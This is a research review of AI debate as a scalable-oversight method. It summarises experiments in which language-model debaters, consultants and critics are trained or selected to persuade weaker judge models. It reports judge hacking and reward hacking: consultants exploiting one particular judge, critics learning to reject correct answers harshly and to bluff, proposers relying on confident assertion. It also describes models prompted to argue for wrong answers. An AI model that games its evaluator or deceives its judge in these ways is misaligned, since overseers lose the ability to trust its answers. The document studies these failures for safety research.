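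Rebuttal may have failed because the debaters were bad at it. In the fully trained model's debate about the girlfriend, one side quotes a rehearsed proposal, "I'm going to be needing a wife for at least a year or two". The other side replies that this quotation is not in the story, then gives an identical quotation as the actual line and insists that the two are different. The software had verified the quotation both times, so the judge could learn from the exchange only that one debater was confused. A good reply would have pointed out that a marriage of a year or two is not forever.

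The experiment can't rule out that the judge also ignored good rebuttals. To test that, researchers could give the judge replies written by skilled people or by a much stronger model, and compare its verdicts with and without them. Arnesen and colleagues' finding is therefore about two-turn debates between small models and is only weak evidence against rebuttal in general.

### What the debaters learned

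By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-trained model. The consultant used 70% fewer quotations, although that change was barely significant. In the fully trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first speech, even though its prompt had asked for new material. The consultant had therefore learned to win with fewer quotations, even though the judge's instructions for consultancy said to trust only verified ones.

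Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent discourages this. A bare assertion might persuade a judge who sees nothing else, but it looks weak next to a rival speech full of quotations. If a trick works equally well for right and wrong answers, a model that learns it becomes more persuasive without making the judge more accurate, which fits what happened to the consultants.

The number of quoted words is a crude measure of evidence, though. In the same debate about the girlfriend, the side arguing for marriage quotes a long passage, unrelated to marriage, in which the man kicks a broken elevator door and limps home to telephone the repair staff. Some of the extra quotation may be padding that the debater learned to add because the judge favored verified text.

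Using a second judge is another way to check for tricks of this kind. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which they had not trained to judge debates, judge the saved versions of each model. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debater learned to argue in ways that work on judges in general, while the consultant learned what worked on one particular judge.

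The 0.98 correlation reflects persuasion rather than truth, so a trick that fooled both judges would raise it. Both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. The consultants' correlation may be lower partly because their win rates covered a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation. A stronger test would use a judge from another developer and measure accuracy as well as win rate.

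### More training or more data?

Every version of the debater in the final test came from a single training run on the same 15,024 pairs. The judge was more accurate with the versions that won more often, and Arnesen and colleagues expect further optimisation to raise accuracy again. That is a reasonable guess, but accuracy rose slowly. It increased by 4 percentage points as the win rate went from 31% to 67%, a gap of about 260 Elo points. If accuracy kept rising at that rate, which nobody has tested, gaining another 10 percentage points would require a debater that beat the fully trained one about 98% of the time.

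The results are weaker evidence about how much data debate training needs. Versions saved later had trained for more steps and, during the first pass through the data, had also seen more of the pairs, so the effects of steps and data can't be separated. Comparing models from before and after the second iteration wouldn't help much either, because that iteration doubled the data, but the new pairs came from better debaters and the team changed the learning rate. To measure the effect of data, someone would have to train the same starting model on, say, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 pairs from one source and choose the best number of steps for each.

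The run also gave the debaters fairly little opportunity to learn to exploit the judge. At 32 pairs per update, one pass through the data takes only about 470 updates, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model limits how unusual the debaters' behavior can become. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger debaters might learn to overwhelm the judge with arguments too complicated to settle. In 2026, Carro and colleagues, who count the NYU result among the evidence for debate training, still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

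No experiment published in 2025 appears to have followed this up by updating the weights of assigned-side debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tests debate across a wider range of models and judges than earlier work, which it notes had tried only a few models and had not explicitly compared judges. It shows how debate changes with the strength of the models, but not how training on debates changes a model. The closest study is *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which returns to QuALITY with the story hidden from the judge and measures win rate and judge accuracy in much the same way as the NYU team. It makes debaters more persuasive by evolving their strategies, without DPO.

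## Does selecting more persuasive arguments help the judge?

Researchers can use best-of-N selection of arguments to make a debater more persuasive without training it. Several teams have done this to guess what debate training would do.

The results are mixed. On QuALITY, where the judge cannot see the story, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. On tasks where the judge reads the same question as the debaters, persuasiveness made little difference. In tests from 2026, adding a critic often led to better answers, but selecting the critic's most damaging attack produced no detectable further improvement.

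### What best-of-N can imitate

Suppose a model has written a pool of K arguments, and the judge's scores rank them from 1 (worst) to K (best). Best-of-N draws N arguments from the pool at random, with replacement, and keeps the highest-ranked one. The probability that it keeps the argument with rank r is

P(r) = (r/K)^N − ((r − 1)/K)^N

Here (r/K)^N is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower, and ((r − 1)/K)^N is the chance that every draw ranks below r. The difference is the chance that r is the highest rank drawn. In a pool of 50, the top argument has a 2% chance of selection when N is 1, 18% when N is 10 and 33% when N is 20. A larger N therefore shifts the output further towards what the judge likes.

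P(r) cannot exceed N/K, so best-of-N cannot make any argument more than N times as likely as it was before. If a model uses a trick in one argument out of 10,000, best-of-16 will produce it at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the trick wins every time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each win makes the trick a little more common and the next batch then contains more examples of it to reward.

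Best-of-N also selects an argument for each question separately. When Anthropic's debater produced a stock opening that persuaded the judge, training could make the debater use that opening more often. Best-of-N would select the opening wherever it appeared, but the model would be no more likely to write it on the next question. Arcadia Alignment lists this among the limits of its own experiments, since reinforcement learning might favour tricks that persuade a judge whatever the question.

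There is some evidence that best-of-N is still an informative substitute for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares the two methods when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward model, with a second, "gold" reward model representing true quality. Reinforcement learning had to move the model further from its starting point to get the same effect. But the relationship between the imperfect score and the gold score was similar for both methods, including the point where further optimisation starts to lower the gold score. Those experiments had no opponent, though, and Arcadia Alignment concedes that the correspondence is less simple with two players.

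### Persuasion with a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) applied best-of-N to three-round debates on QuALITY. In each round, the strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo (then a leading model), wrote 16 candidate arguments of about 100 words each. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story, saw each candidate beside the dummy reply "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." The program kept the candidate that made this copy most confident in the debater's answer.

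The dummy was needed because both sides wrote at the same time, so the opponent's real argument did not exist yet. Using the dummy meant that the selection favoured arguments that sound good against an empty reply rather than ones that anticipate a strong reply.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76% after a debate, compared with 48% when the judge saw only the question and the two answers. Consultancy raised it to just 54%. A judge that read the story itself scored about 93%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between a blind judge and an informed one. (Human judges did better than the models with the same kind of debate.)

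These figures show that debate helped, but not whether more persuasive debaters helped more. To find out, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four models, using different values of N and, in some cases, a step in which the debater revised its argument after reading a critique. They computed each debater's Elo rating from matches on 291 questions. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

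1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with its rating. This is encouraging for training, since ratings, like win rates, can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

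With consultants, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as N rose, because selection improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers, which left more room to improve at defending false ones. The NYU team later found a milder effect when it trained consultants. They became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy stayed flat.

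### How much of the trend is persuasion?

The best predictor of a debater's rating was its underlying model. GPT-4-Turbo is better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at both finding relevant passages and arguing, so a trend across models can't isolate the effect of persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues also plotted only the best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, and the judge's accuracy still rose with the debaters' win rate. That is better evidence, although it still combines two models.

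Much of the benefit came from quotations. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but not quote. Free argument therefore seems to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, so the rating may have partly measured skill at finding evidence.

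Khan and colleagues normally selected arguments with the same model that judged the debates. When they selected arguments with GPT-4-Base instead, the judge was less accurate and the link between rating and accuracy weakened. They assumed that the debaters' ratings had not changed, which may explain some of the weaker link. But accuracy also rose with rating when the judges were Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, neither of which had selected any arguments.

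It is unclear whether the trend continues for the strongest debaters. GPT-4-Turbo became no more persuasive beyond best-of-16, possibly because the researchers also made its sampling more random at best-of-32. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* notes that accuracy may rise less steeply at the top of Khan and colleagues' range.

Khan and colleagues had also tried debate without hidden information. On nine of the ten benchmarks they tested, GPT-4 did worse when it debated and judged the questions than when it answered them directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Using Claude 2 as a weaker judge of GPT-4's debates didn't help either.

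### A smaller effect on other tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind team ran debates on nine datasets. Three were reading tasks in which the text was hidden from the judge. In five others, including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth combined text and images.

The debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote four candidate arguments per turn and chose the most persuasive one itself. This raised its rating compared with writing a single argument, but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. The team called the result a "mildly negative sign" for debate training. The experiment is a weaker test than Khan and colleagues' because the debater had fewer candidates to choose from and the selector was not always the same model as the judge.

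The team also compared five debaters in one-turn debates: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. On the reading tasks, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. On the tasks without a hidden text, the debaters differed less in both rating and judge accuracy, probably because a judge who has the whole question can ignore the debaters. The slopes of accuracy against rating in the two papers aren't exactly comparable, because the Google DeepMind team divided rating differences by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead means a 61% win rate.

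Debate itself helped the judges little on the five text-only tasks. Compared with answering directly, GPT-3.5 became more accurate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro did not change significantly (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the two mid-strength judges, are the most informative, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

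The judge's mistakes suggest that a more persuasive honest debater might not help much, because the judge can misread a valid argument. The team read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case.

The results were better when one debater could choose its side, as a model would in the original proposal. The Google DeepMind team compared this with open consultancy, which has no opponent. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether or not it had chosen correctly. With an opponent, they caught wrong choices much more often but also rejected more right ones. The model chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions and 88% of the reading questions, so the judges' overall accuracy was no higher with debate. Debate may still be a better training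 signal because it is less likely to reward the model's existing mistakes.

### Answers that survive the best attack

In all these experiments, the debaters argued for answers from a fixed list. Arcadia Alignment instead had a model write its own solutions and measured how often the selected solution was right. It also let both the proposer and the critic select, so each responded to the other, as in self-play.

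The model first builds a tree by writing many answers to one question and many critiques of each answer. The judge scores each pair of answer and critique with the probability that the answer is correct. The critic then uses best-of-M to pick critiques that lower this score, which gives each answer an expected score against these critiques. The proposer uses best-of-N to pick the answer with the highest expected score.

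The table gives invented scores for three answers with three critiques each.

| Answer | Judge alone | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average (M = 1) | M = 2 | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| B (right) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| C (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

Answer A is wrong but looks good, and only the third critique exposes it. The judge prefers A without critiques, and also when its scores are averaged over all three. When M is 2, the selection formula gives the most damaging critique a weight of 5/9, the next 3/9 and the mildest 1/9. A's score is then (5 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.9)/9, or 0.42, so B now scores higher.

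Increasing the proposer's N makes it more likely to pick the answer the judge ranks highest, which helps if the ranking is right and does harm if it is wrong. With N = 1, the proposer picks B a third of the time. With N = 10, it picks B 98% of the time if the critic selects with M = 2, but only 2% of the time without a critic.

### Code, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment tested 28 questions from three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 has puzzles where the solver must find the rule behind a set of coloured grids, and miniF2F has mathematical statements to prove in a form that the Lean software can check. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model.

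Selection without a critic led to judge hacking on the ten programming questions from LiveCodeBench. On ARC-AGI-1, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. So selecting against a weak judge isn't always harmful, but a developer without an answer key couldn't tell whether it had raised accuracy or led to judge hacking.

Adding a critic generally improved the answers and reduced judge hacking on miniF2F and LiveCodeBench. Letting the proposer reply to the critique raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On miniF2F, replying lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, which suggests it helped the proposer defend bad proofs.

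A debate also contains more text than an answer alone, which could explain the gain. Arcadia Alignment therefore gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and reply. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on miniF2F.

Selecting the critic's strongest attacks instead of its ordinary ones barely changed accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on another 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time.

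The judge answered with a single word, "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of both words. It could not reason before answering, though a judge in real training probably could. When Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason on LiveCodeBench and sampled it eight times per debate, the only considerable change was that the judge became more accurate when there was no critic. The debaters could not reason privately either. A critic would sometimes list several supposed flaws, withdraw them, and only then find a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it.

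The method is cheaper than a training run but still expensive. Each question took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost roughly $500, so 28 questions would cost about $14,000. But once the tree exists, the researchers can calculate the result for any N and M without generating more text.

### Why did selecting the strongest attack add so little?

The ordinary critic (M = 1) was already a strong baseline because each answer's score was averaged over 50 critiques, which removes much of the luck of drawing just one. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging ones had a minimal effect, except on LiveCodeBench when the proposer could reply. A training run that draws one critique per answer would get a noisier reward, although some of that noise would cancel out over many updates.

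Selection also helped on some questions and hurt on others. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, it favoured critiques that found an input on which the program failed. One of these questions is how many steps, on average, a random walk from the centre of a tree with N arms of length M takes to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), that fits the sample answer but is wrong in general.

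One critique tested the formula on two arms of length 1 and calculated an answer of 6, which matched the formula. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4 for the same case and presented the case as a counterexample, after which the judge's estimate fell to 0%. Both calculations were wrong. The walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The case does refute the formula, but the judge rejected the program because of a miscalculation.

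A critic could make the same kind of mistake about a correct program, and a judge that cannot check the arithmetic might accept it. On another LiveCodeBench question, even the strongest critic could not find a working counterexample, and selecting its most persuasive attacks lowered accuracy. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

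The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. As M rises, the effect should grow, but the estimate becomes noisier because it depends on fewer critiques. Arcadia Alignment considers the question open and suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. Best-of-N may never make the proposer that strong. Kenton and colleagues, who trained both players with reinforcement learning, report that debate's main benefit emerged during training.

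## What happens when debaters are trained by reinforcement learning against a weaker judge?

In 2026, two teams used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. One team was in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, and the other was Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In both experiments, the proposer solved more problems after debate training than after answer-only training.

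The MATS team's judge rejected more and more correct answers, while Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did under answer-only training. Their limits on critique length probably explain much of the difference.

### The MATS experiment

The MATS team used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions.

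The team compared RLVR, answer-only training and two forms of debate. In the shorter debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. In the longer one, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again, so the critic spoke last in both. The players reasoned privately before writing, but each piece of text, private or public, was limited to 768 tokens (about 550 words), which left little room to solve a hard problem.

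Each training step used 64 problems, with eight debates on each. A run of 100 steps therefore took 51,200 debates and cost about $250.

With the Llama judge, both forms of debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than answer-only training but less than RLVR, as the team had predicted. When a copy of Qwen judged instead, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could grade solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

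These results come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for answer-only training. Either could explain part of debate's lead.

The Llama judge's accuracy also began to fall sharply about 50 steps into the longer debate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, correct or not. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

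### How a proposer learns from a bad judge

A proposer can keep improving under a deteriorating judge as long as the judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The size of that difference matters because the MATS team's algorithm rewarded each solution relative to the other solutions to the same problem. Suppose a fraction p of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts correct solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b, so a correct solution beats the average by

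a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b)

By the same reasoning, a wrong solution falls short of the average by p(a − b). The proposer's learning therefore depends on the difference between a and b, however often it loses. If a harsh critic cuts a from 90% to 30% and b from 50% to 5%, the difference shrinks from 40 points to 25, and correct solutions still earn more than wrong ones. If the critic gets the judge to reject everything, the difference is zero and the proposer learns nothing. The MATS run ended before that happened, so it doesn't show that accuracy would have kept rising.

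When rewards are relative, the formula also implies that a one-point fall in a weakens the average signal exactly as much as a one-point rise in b. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, consider it worse for a judge to accept wrong answers than to reject correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

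### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. They trained on half the problems and kept the other half for validation. The model they trained, called the policy, was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

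One set of weights was used for both the proposer and the critic. For each problem, the program randomly picked which role to train. To train the proposer, it sampled several solutions and one critique of each. To train the critic, it fixed one solution and sampled several critiques of it. Only the outputs of the role being trained contributed to the update. Separate models would have needed twice the memory, but with shared weights, learning one role can interfere with learning the other.

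Each reward was the average of eight votes by the frozen judge. If the judge has a 75% chance of accepting a solution, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of eight has one of 0.15. Averaging reduces this noise but can't correct a consistent mistake, so a wrong solution that the judge accepts every time still earns the full reward.

Before any penalties, the two players' rewards always added up to 1, so the game was constant-sum. Subtracting a half from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

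Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning had no length limit. In early runs without the word limits, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to accept longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They now think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

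### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. The calculation starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that it rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects. Then

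MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The invented judge from the first section accepted 48 of 60 correct answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones before training. Its MCC was therefore (48 × 28 − 12 × 12) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40) = 1,200 / 2,400 = 0.5.

A judge that accepts every answer can be quite accurate, but its MCC counts as zero. MCC can also be used to detect hacking by either player, because it falls when the judge accepts too many wrong answers or rejects too many correct ones.

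Small changes in MCC need careful interpretation because MCC also depends on how many answers are correct. If the judge in the example accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, but 75 of 100 answers were correct, its MCC would drop from 0.50 to 0.46. The steady decline that Kenton and colleagues saw in answer-only training continued as the proposer's accuracy fell, so a growing share of correct answers can't explain it.

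### A two-point gain

| Training method | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 3 | 72.63% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% |

Debate's peak was 2.11 percentage points higher than that of answer-only training. To put this in proportion, Kenton and colleagues divide it by the gap between answer-only training and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

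By this measure, debate recovered 45% of what a developer loses by using a weak judge instead of an answer key. The percentage is sensitive to small errors. It would be 24% if debate's true peak were one point lower and 67% if it were one point higher. The RLVR peak comes from only one run.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate training peaks higher than answer-only training, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. Their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference between the peaks. If the true standard error were twice as large, the probability would be about 93%.

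The way they located the peaks may also have helped debate slightly. For each run, they picked the point in training with the best result and measured accuracy using the answers from that same point, which favours results that are high by chance. Debate stayed near its peak for longer, so it had more chances to produce such a result.

### Why holding the peak matters

In answer-only training, accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate training, it rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed there. Kenton and colleagues consider this difference more important than the two-point gain.

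Without an answer key to locate the peak, a developer using answer-only training would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model than the 72.6% figure suggests. With debate training, stopping late made the model only slightly worse.

A win rate can stay flat while both players are still changing, so Kenton and colleagues matched versions of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no sign that they were cycling through strategies that each beat the last without lasting progress.

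The answer-only proposer learned to rely on shortcuts, confident assertion, and text designed to influence the judge's evaluation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In one published problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

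The proposer assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, so that only the set of letters remaining from 1 to 7 can vary, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The judge accepted 128, even though its own summary described the secretary typing letter 9 last rather than first.

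One sentence from a critic could have exposed that assumption. In a published debate from late in training, the critic does something similar. The proposer has to minimise an expression, and its answer relies on a value at which a certain cubic equation would need three positive roots. The critic correctly points out that the equation has only one real root at that value, so the supposed minimum is impossible, and the judge rejects the solution.

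### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems by itself. Answer-only training led to hacking very quickly. Debate with a critique did better, and adding a rebuttal did best, on both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

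This is the best evidence so far that rebuttal can help in training. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to untrained debaters, but left open whether rebuttals help in training. Early runs by Kenton and colleagues with the standard judge also showed no benefit from a rebuttal, perhaps because that judge could already check most critiques without one.

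The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy figures, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, for instance by citing claims that the proposer had not made. When the proposer could reply, it also became more aggressive. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than before, possibly because the conflicting accounts gave it a reason to check.

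### What the critic can and cannot learn

The default prompt instructed the critic to be honest, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved like a critic prompted only to make the strongest case against the solution. Training rewarded the critic for rejections, and this outweighed the instruction to be honest.

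Kenton and colleagues also tried critics with frozen weights. In these preliminary runs, the proposer did no better than with answer-only training and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. A proposer can learn what a fixed critic misses, just as it can with a fixed judge. In the earlier best-of-N tests, choosing the critic's strongest attacks added almost nothing, which is evidence against this conclusion, but best-of-N may not change the proposer enough to make a fixed critic outdated. Kenton and colleagues published no figures for the frozen critics, so their conclusion needs a fuller test.

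The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. To test whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic in two ways that used the answer key. The critic learned to mark solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for marking them correctly itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

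So the policy could tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had difficulty conveying this to the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give useful feedback, or too unlikely to change its initial opinion. A critic can therefore meet Elasky and colleagues' condition of classifying answers better than the judge, and still fail to convince the judge. This may be one reason debate fell short of RLVR, though Kenton and colleagues say they don't know why accuracy levelled off.

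### A smaller training set

When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to 20% of its original size, answer-only training and RLVR both improved faster on the training problems but did worse on the validation problems. The damage was much greater for RLVR, whose reward rose quickly on training problems but lagged far behind on validation problems. The gap was small for answer-only training.

The small gap between training and validation was partly a bad sign, because the reward measured how well the proposer convinced the judge. A small gap normally means that a model has learned something general, and a way of exploiting the judge's errors can work on almost any problem. The mathematics needed for one problem may be useless for the next, so a proposer can learn to fool the judge from fewer examples than it needs to get better at mathematics.

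When a model trains on fewer problems, it runs out of new mathematics to learn before it runs out of ways to influence the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that even a small number of problems on which hacking is rewarded could affect a model's behaviour widely. More varied problems might help the model's mathematical skill catch up with its ability to influence the judge, but the experiment didn't separate variety from repetition, since a model that trains for the same number of steps on a fifth of the problems sees each one five times as often. The published comparison covers answer-only training and RLVR but not debate, so we don't know how debate responds to less data.

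### Models told to give wrong answers

To test whether debate training works on models that are not already trying to be right, Kenton and colleagues ran versions in which the prompt told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a peak similar to that of the normal runs, both with and without a critic. Apparently, the proposer could win votes more easily by solving the problem than by hiding an error. In runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept bluffing and the judge did worse, but the proposer's accuracy still recovered. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a habit acquired in training.

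Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested a harder case, using multiple-choice questions to train the same Qwen model as the MATS team. They first taught it to answer wrongly on every subject. During debate training, they told it to keep answering wrongly on health questions, about 14% of the total, and to answer the rest normally.

Accuracy recovered well on the other subjects but much more slowly on health questions, and extra rounds of debate slowed the recovery on health further. The choice of judge made little difference. Brown and colleagues found that health lagged because improvement on the other subjects no longer carried over to it, not because the debaters were deceiving the judge, which usually penalised their attempts to answer wrongly. When they removed the instruction, the improvement carried over almost perfectly. When health questions made up half of the training set, both groups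 of questions recovered at the same rate.

This may explain why the proposer in the Google DeepMind experiment recovered so easily. It was instructed to be wrong on every problem, so every update worked against that instruction. Training corrects a fault much less when it appears only in a narrow set of cases. Brown and colleagues' debates used small models and simple questions, so the result is suggestive at best for stronger systems.

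### Why did the two judges behave differently?

Kenton and colleagues think the main difference is saturation, meaning the starting model had already mastered most of the task. They believe the MATS team's debaters could solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions from the start, so the team handicapped them by restricting their reasoning. If so, some of the rise in accuracy might come from the debaters learning to fit skills they already had into 768 tokens. But that would apply to all four training methods, so it can't explain why debate did better than answer-only training.

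Saturation could also explain the judge's decline. This argument draws on *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which studies models trained on the verdicts of judges without an answer key. In the main experiment, a Qwen model answered school mathematics questions with its reasoning suppressed and judged its own answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% after training, while the share that were correct stayed at only about 20%.

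Zhou derives a limit on how far this can go. With p, a and b as before, the difference between the share of answers accepted and the share that are correct is

pa + (1 − p)b − p = (1 − p)b − p(1 − a)

The gap between a proposer's acceptance rate and its accuracy, p, can't exceed 1 − p, which it reaches when the judge accepts everything. The gap can therefore be as large as 80 points for a proposer that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou's results fit this, with a gap of about 9 to 13 points when the models could reason at length and got most answers right.

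The same equation gives a limit for the critic, since the difference is −p if the judge rejects everything. On a saturated task, most of the critic's possible gains therefore come from attacking correct solutions. For example, if a task is easy and 90% of answers are correct, the proposer has little to gain from hacking, but a critic can make the judge wrongly reject up to 90% of answers. An honest critic could win only the remaining 10%.

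This accounts for two features of the MATS results. The critic turned against correct answers, and accuracy in answer-only training rose throughout instead of peaking and collapsing. That second feature also means that the MATS experiment could not have shown debate preventing such a collapse, because there was none to prevent. (A run of only 100 steps may also have been too short to produce one.)

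Saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over on problems that were far from saturated when they did not limit its length. This result makes the word limit the better-supported explanation, since it is the only proposed cause that either team changed while keeping the task the same. The MATS critic could write about 550 words per turn, at least three and a half times as much as any critic in the main Google DeepMind runs.

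The MATS team blamed the problem on the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last. These rules may well be necessary for the problem to arise, but they aren't sufficient. The critic in the two-turn Google DeepMind debates had the same incentive and also spoke last, yet the problem didn't arise there.

The strength of the judge seems to affect how quickly its judgments go wrong. The Llama judge's performance declined faster than the Qwen judge's, and the weakened Gemini judge was misled by bluffs that the standard one mostly resisted. These results don't cleanly separate the causes, because the two teams also used different models, algorithms and measures of judge performance. Repeating the MATS experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques would be an easy first step toward separating them.

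If the argument from saturation is right, debate training may become harder to keep stable as it succeeds. As the proposer improves, the critic has fewer real errors to find and more to gain from inventing them. The Google DeepMind runs levelled off at around 75%, so they don't show what would happen at 95%.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Kenton and colleagues plan to use only the proposer's first answer once the model is deployed, so they mostly don't mind what the critic does as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. The MATS team similarly suggests that a worsening judge might be acceptable if the proposer's answers still improve.

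Word limits prevent the critic from overwhelming the judge, but they may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Even within the limits, their critic still resorted to emphatic, superficial claims. The proposer and the critic also share weights, so a developer who discards the critic's text still deploys a model that spent about half of its training learning to win arguments, sometimes by bluffing. The Google DeepMind experiment measured whether the model's answers were correct but did not measure whether this training made it less honest elsewhere.

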